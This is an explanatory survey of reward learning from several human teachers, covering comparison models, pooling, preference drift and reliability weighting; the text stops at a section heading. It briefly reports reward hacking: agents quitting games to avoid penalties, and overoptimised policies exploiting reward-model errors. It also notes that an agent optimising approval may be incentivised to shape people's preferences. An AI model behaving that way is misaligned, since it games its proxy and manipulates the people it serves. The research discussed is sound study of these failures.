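# Reward learning from several interactive teachers when objectives and preferences change

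## What is reward learning from several teachers, and what can change?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers what it should do from people's judgements of its behaviour. It replaces a scoring rule that a programmer would otherwise have to write in advance, and such rules are hard to get right. For example, "clean the kitchen" has to become a formula over camera images and joint angles, and the system can ignore anything the formula leaves out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists examples of the resulting failures, including game-playing agents that quit a game early because quitting avoided negative points.

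In the simplest version of reward learning, there is one teacher with one settled idea of good behaviour. A teacher is any person whose feedback the system trains on, or any program standing in for such a person. In practice, several people often give the feedback, they disagree, and what they want may change during training. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning developed around rewards that are always the same for the same situation, whereas human preferences keep drifting. Even work that tries to model people more realistically tends to assume that they don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several methods that allow for uncertain or error-prone humans, and notes that all of them treat the human's way of acting as fixed over time.

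### Agents, rewards and objectives

The agent is the system that acts. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and ends up in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A reward is a number that rates a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies them once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps adds 8.1 to the return. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

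Ordinarily that search takes the reward as known. In reward learning nobody has written the reward down, so a reward model supplies an estimate. This is a function, today typically a neural network, that the learner fits to the teachers' feedback. ("Learner" here means the agent together with its reward model.)

A single number can hide why two teachers disagree. It often helps to split behaviour into objectives, which are separate dimensions such as speed and gentleness, and to give each piece of behaviour a vector of scores (s₁, …, s_d), one per objective. A teacher's weights (w₁, …, w_d) say how much each objective counts for that teacher, and they add up to 1. The teacher's utility for the behaviour is the weighted sum

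u = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes each teacher this way and keeps a separate set of weights for how much each teacher counts for the learner.

For example, a household robot might have three candidate policies, called Fast, Gentle and Middle. Teacher A puts a weight of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on gentleness, and teacher B reverses these weights. Fast scores 11 on speed and 2 on gentleness, so A's utility for it is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 2 = 9.2. The same calculation gives the other utilities.

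| Policy | Speed | Gentleness | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 11 | 2 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| Gentle | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A and B rank the three policies in opposite orders, although they would agree on how quick and how careful the robot is. Later B changes to weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on gentleness, which puts Fast at the top of B's ranking too. The robot can't see any of these numbers and has only what A and B tell it.

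### From scores to comparisons

Teachers can score an agent's behaviour, with a rating from 1 to 10 or a button for praise and blame. They can also advise the agent on which action to take, demonstrate the task, or say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses six forms of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a flawed attempt, descriptions that attach a value to some feature of the situation, and preferences between two such descriptions.

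Each form of feedback has a drawback. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but the teacher has to be able to do the task, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Scores are easy for a learner to use, but people struggle to keep them consistent because nothing ensures that a 7 on Monday means the same as a 7 on Friday. In a comparison, each option serves as a reference for the other, but each answer carries very little information.

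People trained agents with human reward before deep-learning systems made the method well known. Between May and October 2000, 254 users of the text-based online world LambdaMOO sent a chat agent 3,171 rewards and punishments, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot*. Knox and Stone's TAMER (2009) fitted a model to a trainer's scores and treated each score as a judgment of the action, regardless of the agent's current policy. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) contrasts this with COACH, an algorithm from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues' *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). COACH treats a score as feedback on how the action compares with what the agent would usually do. In 2011, two groups independently began to infer objectives from preferences between behaviours. The turning point came in 2017,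 when Christiano, Leike and colleagues combined comparisons with deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* and trained simulated robots and Atari players without giving them the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over scores mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. In their tests, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

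To learn from comparisons, the learner needs an assumption about how a teacher's choices relate to what the teacher values. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(x) − r(y))))

P(x over y) is the probability that the teacher picks x over y, and r is the teacher's own reward for each option. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher's choices follow that reward. At β = 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick either option. With a large positive β, the teacher almost certainly picks the better one, and with a negative β, the teacher systematically picks the worse one.

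Suppose β is 1 and B compares Gentle with Middle before the change. The gap in utility is 7.8 − 6.0 = 1.8, so B picks Gentle with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86. B will therefore pick Middle roughly one time in seven, even though B has not changed.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the teachers' actual answers as probable as possible. The standard loss for one answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. In the case above, the loss is 0.15 for a vote for Gentle and 1.95 for a vote for Middle, so answers that the model considered unlikely change it the most.

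Two features of the formula matter when there are several teachers. First, it depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Second, β is always multiplied by the reward gap, so a careful teacher with mild preferences and a careless teacher with strong ones can produce the same pattern of answers. The learner cannot tell from those answers alone which of the two it has. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap widens, which seems to overestimate how reliable people are. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 0.95 however obvious the choice.

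### The loop

An interactive learner collects feedback while it trains. In outline:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and stores what happened.
2. The learner takes pairs of short clips from that experience and asks a teacher which clip is better.
3. The learner refits the reward model to the answers so far.
4. The agent trains on the rewards that the refitted model predicts.
5. The cycle begins again, with clips of the new behaviour.

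The 2017 system collected answers and fitted its reward model while the agent kept acting, so the agent never waited for a person. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. On the simulated robots, about 700 answers were enough to train an agent that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 human answers.

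With more than one teacher, the learner also has to decide whom to ask in step 2 and what to do with conflicting answers in step 3. The simplest policy is pooling, which fits one reward model to everybody's feedback as if it came from a single person. Christiano and colleagues pooled their contractors' answers. On most games, training on these answers worked no better, and sometimes slightly worse, than training on the same number from a scripted teacher (a program that answers according to a known reward). One possible reason they list is inconsistency between contractors. Those contractors had the same instructions, whereas A and B want opposite things, so if the robot pools their answers on Fast against Gentle, the votes mostly cancel.

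The alternative to the loop is to collect feedback once, fit the reward model and freeze it. Christiano and colleagues also tried this, using only questions from the beginning of training. In the game of Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This happens because, as the agent trains, it reaches situations that no teacher has judged, where the frozen model can only extrapolate. An agent that searches for high predicted reward will tend to find the situations where the prediction is too high. The score from the reward model then keeps rising while the teacher's actual satisfaction does not, which researchers call overoptimisation.

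Repeating the loop reduces overoptimisation but doesn't remove it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, refitting and retraining with a small language model. A much larger reward model served as the teacher, judging responses to 1,000 instructions per round. Reward models became more robust from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design tested. Keeping all the comparisons from earlier rounds worked far better than the alternatives.

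That last result comes from an experiment whose stand-in teacher never changed its standards, so old answers were as true as new ones. For the robot, however, B's old answers describe weights that B no longer holds, and a learner that keeps them all will be fitting B's old and new preferences as if they were the same. The experiment is good evidence that new questions are needed when the agent's behaviour changes, but it can't show how to treat old answers when the teacher's standards change.

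Freezing the reward creates another problem when people change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that fitting a reward once and then optimising it can mean serving people as they were when it was fitted. In their example, a therapy chatbot's reward is fitted while its user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if the user would have come to question them.

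### What can change

The task may change. A robot that learned to clear a table may now have to carry laundry, or the household may replace its glasses with plastic ones, so that Fast no longer breaks things. The scores for speed and gentleness then change, even if A and B keep the same weights.

A teacher's weights can also change, as B's do, while the robot's scores stay the same. This is the plainest case of drift, a change over time in what a teacher prefers. In an early example, the Cobot experiment, Isbell and colleagues found that users grew used to the agent's behaviour or bored with it. The agent's average reward fell over the five months, even though it had learned suitable behaviour for the users who showed clear preferences. Drift explains only part of the fall, because satisfied users also tended to stop giving feedback.

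A teacher with an unchanged goal can also judge the same action differently because the agent has improved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with online participants who trained a virtual dog to walk to a target by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it behaved badly for some participants, tolerably for others and well for the rest, and in the third round every participant saw the same tolerable walk. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that walk an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen a tolerable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. The last two groups did not differ reliably, so the result suggests that people reward improvement, but not that they finely adjust their standard to the dog's earlier performance.

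COACH builds this moving standard into its model of the teacher by treating feedback as a measure of an action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of what the agent currently does. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle one gets about +1 when the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once the agent has mastered the best. Comparisons are less affected because the teacher can see the baseline on the screen.

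The pool of teachers can change even when no teacher's preferences do. If A goes away for a month, the robot hears only from B, and the average feedback shifts towards gentleness. Cobot spent most of its time in a virtual room with a changing group of people, usually between five and twenty. Isbell and colleagues therefore had Cobot learn separately from each user and mix the policies of whoever was present. This also stopped a handful of very active users from dominating its behaviour.

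Finally, the agent may influence the preferences it is learning. A robot that always works fast could accustom B to speed, so that B's new answers would partly result from the robot's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues treat this as a different kind of problem from ordinary drift, because the change depends on the agent's policy. An agent that optimises future approval may have an incentive to make people easier to please.

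Any of these changes can be abrupt, gradual or recurring. B might switch weights overnight, making every earlier answer misleading. Or B's weight on speed might rise from 0.2 to 0.6 by 0.01 a week. Gentle then remains B's favourite for 26 weeks while its lead over Fast shrinks from 4.0 to 0.1, and in week 27 Fast overtakes it. A learner that watches only B's first choice would detect no change for half a year, then a sudden one. Tests of agents with several teachers have begun to include such shifts. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, ran navigation agents under concept drift, the general machine-learning term for a change in the relationship that a learner is trying to estimate. When changes recur, old answers become useful again. If B wants gentleness on weekdays and speed at weekends, a robot that discards its weekday answers every Saturday will have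 to relearn B's weekday preferences every Monday.

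## How can a learner tell a changed mind from a disagreement or a mistake?

Suppose the household robot has asked 100 times whether behaviour x is better than behaviour y, and 60 of the answers favour x. At least three quite different situations would produce that record:

- Two teachers hold firm, opposite views, and the one who prefers x happens to give 60 of the answers.
- One teacher preferred x for the first 60 questions and has preferred y ever since.
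- One teacher has a slight, unchanging preference for x and often slips. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 60% chance of picking x when the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

A learner that pools the answers fits the same gap of 0.405 each time and trains the robot to do x. This is correct for the careless teacher, but with the two opposed teachers, x suits only one of them. The teacher who switched now prefers y, and would have to answer y another 21 times before the pooled model favoured it. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same confusion in the datasets used to train language models, where a change in preferences looks like label noise if the model doesn't account for time.

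### Information that separates the three

The learner needs more data about each answer than which option the teacher chose. The table shows what the learner would observe if it also had teacher identifiers, timestamps or repeated questions.

| Situation | Answers split by teacher | Answers in order of time | Same teacher, same question, minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm teachers | One always picks x, the other always y | Mixed throughout, if they take turns at random | Always the same answer |
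| One teacher who switched | One teacher, 60% for x | All x, then all y | Same answer, except across the switch |
| One careless teacher | One teacher, 60% for x | Mixed throughout | Same answer 52% of the time |

The 52% is 0.6² + 0.4², the chance that the careless teacher picks x twice or y twice. If five questions were each asked twice, this teacher would give matching answers to all five only about 4% of the time, so a few repeats that all match are enough to make this much carelessness unlikely.

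Teacher identifiers, timestamps and repeated questions are each insufficient alone. Identifiers can't show whether a single teacher has changed their mind or is being careless. Timestamps can't distinguish a changed mind from a change of shift, in which teacher A answers the first 60 questions and teacher B the other 40. Repeating a question won't reveal a mistake that recurs, and a teacher who misreads a camera angle will probably misread it the same way the second time.

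Preferences can also depend on context. If B's preferences vary with the day of the week, a learner that ignores the day will mistake B's consistent choices for careless ones.

### What pooling recovers

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the teacher's identity, the date, the objective the teacher had in mind or a momentary lapse. The paper writes the utility of an option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The reward model has to give each option a single score without knowing z.

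They prove that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks options by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is an option's probability of beating another drawn at random from the whole set, where a comparison with itself counts as half a win. The result holds because, at the minimum of the loss, each option's predicted wins over all its opponents add up to its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. An option that wins more often must therefore have a higher score. The proof assumes that the learner asks about every pair equally often, has unlimited answers and can give each option any score.

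The Borda count can differ from average utility because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the teacher prefers the chosen option. For example, before B's change of mind, A prefers Fast to Gentle by 5.0 and B prefers Gentle to Fast by 4.0. If B gives 52% of the answers, the average utility, weighted by each teacher's share of the answers, is 6.39 for Fast and 6.07 for Gentle. But if both teachers always pick the option with the higher utility, Gentle wins 52% of their comparisons, and the pooled model ranks it first.

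Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where pooling does not follow the majority. It has three options, here called P, Q and R, whose utilities depend on which of three hidden contexts applies.

| Option | Utility in 60% of cases | Utility in 30% of cases | Utility in 10% of cases | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Q | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
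| R | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

P beats Q in 60% of their comparisons and beats R in 60% of theirs, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57. Q beats P 40% of the time and R 90% of the time, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The pooled model therefore ranks Q first, even though P beats Q in most comparisons and has more than twice Q's average utility.

In this case, removing R reverses the order of P and Q, because P's Borda count is then 0.55 and Q's is 0.45. As an interactive learner improves, it may stop producing behaviour like R, and its new questions will then leave R out. A reward model fitted to the new answers could swap P and Q even though no teacher has changed their mind.

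No fitting method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, one of which always has a utility of 0. In the first case, the other option is worth 3 to half the teachers and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. The teachers' answers split evenly in both cases, so a learner can't tell which option is better on average, even with an unlimited number of answers.

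Mistakes can be less harmful than disagreement. If the hidden context only adds random noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, the pooled ranking matches average utility under mild conditions. The learner can therefore overcome evenly spread carelessness by asking more questions, but disagreement can leave it with the wrong ranking however many it asks. Average utility is also a debatable target, since a few people with extreme preferences can decide the outcome.

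### When the context is missing

Many datasets don't say who gave each answer or why. In that case, the learner can at least estimate how much hidden context there is. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

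Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 60% vote, the fraction in brackets has to be about 0.25. A small gap with little spread fits that as well as a large gap with a lot of spread, so the learner can only estimate the spread by seeing how an option does against many others.

They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. At first the reward model could tell from the user's request which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Their measure r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the mixture. A second version, which spreads probability over ten possible scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. The mixture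 had the lowest r² in both versions, but there is no absolute threshold for detecting one, because 0.53 was the result for the mixture in the first version and for the harmlessness data alone in the second.

The learner can also use the spread to be more cautious. On requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32.1% of the time when it used the average score, but 13.4% of the time when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With the latter method, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. But the learner can't tell from a wide spread alone whether the cause is disagreement, drift or carelessness, and each calls for a different response.

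*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the reward model into four heads that can specialise, each a small network with its own parameters. All four score the same clip. Another network, the gate, takes the whole clip as input and gives the heads weights that add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of their scores. A penalty encourages the gate to use all the heads equally on average. Without it, one head came to dominate within 1,000 passes through the data.

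Yuan and colleagues trained simulated robots on fixed sets of human comparisons and asked no new questions during training. On six locomotion tasks with labels from 100 annotators, PrefMoE averaged 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same model with a single head. On five manipulation tasks with ten annotators, the success rates were 74.6% and 73.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. PrefMoE's extra heads add parameters, which could partly explain the locomotion result. But when they kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the number of annotators, PrefMoE's advantage was negligible with 10 annotators and large with 100, which suggests that diversity among annotators matters too.

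PrefMoE was also more robust to outright errors. After the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the labels that expressed a preference, it kept 88% of its original locomotion score, while the single-head model kept 74%.

PrefMoE doesn't identify which teachers disagree, though. Its gate receives the clip but no information about the teacher, so any given clip gets the same weights and the same final score for A and B. The model can learn that people judge falls by one standard and smooth walking by another. But if two people judge the same walk by opposite standards, the model still outputs one score, and the Borda result applies to it as it does to any other pooled score.

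### Praise that fades while the goal stays the same

If teachers score an action by its advantage over the agent's usual behaviour, as COACH assumes, their praise for the right action fades as the agent learns it. Suppose the right action is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and the agent picks the right one with probability p. The right action's advantage is then 10 − 10p, so the teacher scores it 9 when p is 0.1, 5 when p is 0.5 and 0.1 when p is 0.99. The teacher's preference hasn't changed, but a learner that treats the scores as a direct measure of preference would conclude that the teacher is losing interest in the right action.

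MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of error on a real robot with TAMER, which treats scores as independent of the agent's policy. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it pulled TAMER's estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving. In COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely. COACH learned all five behaviours tested and TAMER learned three, although the only trainer was one of the researchers.

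In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback really is an advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under advantage feedback and two other types.

To tell fading praise from preference drift, the learner has to store the agent's policy at the time of each score. Praise should return when the agent gets worse again if the teacher is scoring improvement, but not if the teacher has stopped caring about the action.

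Fatigue is another possible reason for fading feedback, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge, but feedback doesn't always fade. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake, using a slider that ran from punishment to reward. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline. In interviews, participants explained that they had realised their feedback was working. The study measured how often people responded, while the advantage model predicts how strongly they respond, so the two are compatible. Still, the result shows that a learner shouldn't treat the amount of feedback as a simple measure of either interest or tiredness.

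The same people also used rewards for purposes that the algorithm could not represent. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants favoured praise even in the first quarter, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpret these rewards as advice about what to pick up next, since an empty bowl on the shelf is no achievement. A learner that treats every reward as feedback on past actions would count such advice as a mistake.

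### How consistent people are

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how often people agree with themselves. They showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, but the workers weren't told this. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10.

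| Type of feedback | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Scores within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Scores within 2 points | 77.7% |

If every mismatch were an independent slip and all clips were equally hard, 76.3% agreement would mean that people gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. But the mismatches were not all independent slips. For 74 of the 90 workers, the average rating moved by more than about a tenth of the scale's midpoint between the two halves, and 48 of them became more generous. A worker who becomes more lenient by adding a point to every score still ranks the clips in the same order, whereas a change in what the worker wants would alter that order. A learner should therefore check the ranking before it treats a shift in scores as a change in preferences.

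People also differed from one another, even though they all had the same instructions and watched the same clips. After a correction for the many tests, the average worker's ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the good-or-bad group and 84% in the 0-to-10 group. Yu and colleagues suggest that a learner might use such patterns to tell teachers apart, but much of the apparent disagreement here may come from how people use the scale.

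They also developed a filter that sorts each person's scores into a high group and a low group and rescales them accordingly. Agents trained on the filtered scores outperformed those trained on raw scores or good-or-bad answers, which suggests that a score is more informative when the learner compares it with the same person's other scores.

People's comparisons are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, though with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%. Agreement was low where people had originally called one answer only slightly better, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for small reward gaps.

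When no question has been repeated, a learner can instead compare a person's answers to similar questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searches two existing datasets for cases where the same person scored similar material at least 15 points apart. It finds systematic inconsistencies and argues that some answers may not express a well-formed preference. If the person had no settled view, such an answer is neither a mistake nor a change of mind. Some gaps may also be reasonable reactions to small differences in the text.

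A stronger test would repeat the same questions after both short and long intervals. A careless teacher with fixed preferences should give the same answers about equally often after either interval, apart from any answers they remember. If the teacher's preferences drift, agreement should fall as the interval grows. Yu and colleagues repeated each clip once within a single session, and the chatbot retest used only the three-day interval, so neither study can show how much of the inconsistency was real change in preferences.

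## How much should each teacher's feedback count?

A learner that knows who gave each answer can give some teachers more weight than others. Suppose three teachers compare x and y. One is right 90% of the time, one 60% and one 20%. The most accurate teacher chooses x and the other two choose y, so a majority vote picks y.

The better method is to weight each vote by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the teacher's chance of being right.

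| Chance of being right | Log-odds | Vote | Evidence for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | x | +2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 | y | −0.41 |
| 20% | −1.39 | y | +1.39 |

The evidence adds up to 3.18, which gives x a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−3.18)), or about 0.96. The vote for y from the teacher who is right 20% of the time counts towards x, because reversing that teacher's answers makes them right 80% of the time. This teacher is therefore more informative than one who is right 60% of the time.

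This calculation assumes that x and y were equally likely to be better beforehand, and that the teachers make mistakes independently. If two teachers who are each right 60% of the time always give the same answer because they watch through the same bad camera, their votes add up to 0.81 when the true figure is 0.41.

Advise, a 2013 algorithm, applies these weights to a teacher's judgments of whether an agent's actions are right or wrong. If the teacher is correct with probability C and has approved an action Δ more times than they have rejected it, Advise weights that action by C^Δ(1 − C)^(−Δ), whose logarithm is Δ times the teacher's log-odds of being correct. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) points out that Advise needs to know C in advance, which is often impractical, and extends the algorithm to estimate C for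 each teacher as feedback arrives.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The difficulty is circular, because the learner needs the right answers to grade the teachers and needs the grades to work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers may record different things and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their solution alternates between the two unknowns. A simple version for comparisons works like this:

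1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each teacher's accuracy as the share of their answers that match.
3. Recompute the probability of each answer, weighting the votes by the log-odds of those accuracies.
4. Re-estimate the accuracies from these probabilities. A teacher who chose an answer with a probability of 0.96 gets 0.96 of a point for it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

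Suppose the three teachers above each answer the same 100 questions. On average, all three agree on 14, and the 90% teacher is outvoted on 30, the 60% teacher on 12 and the 20% teacher on 44. Step 2 therefore estimates their accuracies at 70%, 88% and 56%, wrongly ranking the 60% teacher first. Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". Here, the 90% teacher overtakes the 60% teacher only in the eighth round of corrections, after which the estimates gradually approach the true values.

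The correction works because how often teachers agree depends on how accurate they are. If two teachers with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes, then twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The 90% and 60% teachers agree on 58% of questions, and 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16 = 0.8 × 0.2. Three teachers form three pairs, which give three equations for the three accuracies.

But accuracies of 10%, 40% and 80% satisfy the same equations, because reversing both signs in a product leaves it unchanged. We can't tell from the answers which solution is correct. Starting from the majority gives the right one here, but it would give the wrong one if most teachers were reliably wrong.

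Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern's *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) is an early use of agreement patterns in reinforcement learning from comparisons. It uses a spectral method to infer each user's reliability from how the users' answers vary together, weights the users accordingly, and fits the reward model to the combined answers. The tests compared it with majority voting in simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that every user answered every question. With human teachers, that would multiply the labeling work for each comparison by the size of the crowd.

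### A separate β for each teacher

The simple version above also treats every question as equally hard. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't, and it extends naturally to several teachers if each teacher k has their own rationality parameter β_k and all of them share one reward R:

P(teacher k picks x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_k(R(x) − R(y)))).

A teacher with a β of 2.2 picks the better option 90% of the time when the reward gap is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. Because R is a function of the behaviour itself, the learner can also estimate teachers' reliability even if no two of them have answered the same question.

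Since β is always multiplied by the reward gap, the answers still can't fix either one on its own. Suppose one teacher picks x over y 88% of the time and another 73%, which correspond to log-odds of 2 and 1. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| R(x) − R(y) | First teacher's β | Second teacher's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 |

From the answers, the learner can tell that the first β is twice the second, but not how large either is. It therefore has to fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the largest |β| to 1. The choice of scale doesn't affect which behaviour ranks highest, but the sign of the βs does, because the last explanation implies that y is better and that both teachers are systematically wrong. A learner that accepted that explanation would train the robot to do the opposite of what the teachers want.

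Even the ratio measures reliability only if the teachers share a reward, because a careful teacher with milder preferences also gets a lower β.

### Trust, ignore or reverse

TriTrust-PBRL, a method by Hosseini and colleagues, jointly learns a shared reward model and a signed trust value for each teacher. Trust plays the role of β. The learner follows teachers with positive trust, ignores those with trust near zero, and reverses the answers of those with negative trust.

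Each answer changes trust in the teacher in proportion to the predicted reward gap multiplied by the prediction error. Trust rises when the teacher tends to pick the option that the reward model already ranks higher, and falls when the teacher tends to pick the other one. If the teacher answers at random, trust moves back towards zero on average. These updates depend on the current reward model, so if it starts out ranking options backwards, trust will rise for the wrong teachers.

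The method therefore starts with a predicted reward of zero for everything and equal trust in every teacher. The first update is close to ordinary pooling, and its direction depends on whether there are more reliable or reversed teachers. Once the reward model has a rough ranking, the teachers' trust values start to differ. To fix the scale, the learner squashes each trust value into the range −1 to 1, then divides by the largest absolute value. It also multiplies each answer's loss by a weight proportional to the teacher's absolute trust, so a teacher with half the trust has roughly a quarter of the influence on the reward model.

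Hosseini and colleagues prove that ideal data would determine the reward and the trust values, except that a constant could be added to the reward and the signs of both could be reversed together. The proof requires the comparisons to link all the behaviours in one network. It also requires the teachers to be linked by shared questions about behaviours of unequal reward, because a shared question forces two teachers' scales to match. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find this solution or choose the right sign.

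The test of the choice of sign used artificial data and no agent. A run counted as correct if the correlation between the learned and true rewards was above 0.5. The table shows the share of 200 runs that were correct, depending on how the reward model started.

| Teachers | Reward starts at zero | Large random starting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
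| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten teachers, starting from a zero reward succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the two groups were equal. Random teachers made little difference except near a tie. Starting from small random rewards instead of zero also worked in at least 92% of runs.

TriTrust-PBRL was then added to PEBBLE, an existing algorithm that trains agents interactively from comparisons. Four scripted teachers, one with reversed preferences, answered separate sets of questions. On Sweep-Into, a simulated manipulation task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an oracle trained on the true reward. PEBBLE alone stayed near zero, and RIME, which looks for suspicious individual answers, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. On a simulated running task,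 TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 and the best alternative scored 570.

The advantage was smaller when the fourth teacher answered at random, which is the more common problem. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they compared against were not designed for reversed teachers, and that the identifiability theorem does not cover these runs because no two teachers answered the same question. Only the shared reward network connected the teachers.

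An experiment on a walking task tested whether a reversed teacher is more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons from two reliable teachers and three random ones, the agent scored 263. Replacing one of the random teachers with a reversed one raised the score to 533. The same replacement helped in three of the four matched pairs of teacher mixtures, but the benefit had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. In another test on this task, a version with a Dawid-Skene-style accuracy for each teacher levelled off at around 850, compared with 950 for signed trust, and later became unstable.

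These results show that the method can use a reversed teacher's feedback when most of the other teachers are reliable. But every teacher was a script with a constant β, so the results provide little evidence about how often or why people consistently give reversed feedback.

### Reliability weights for language models

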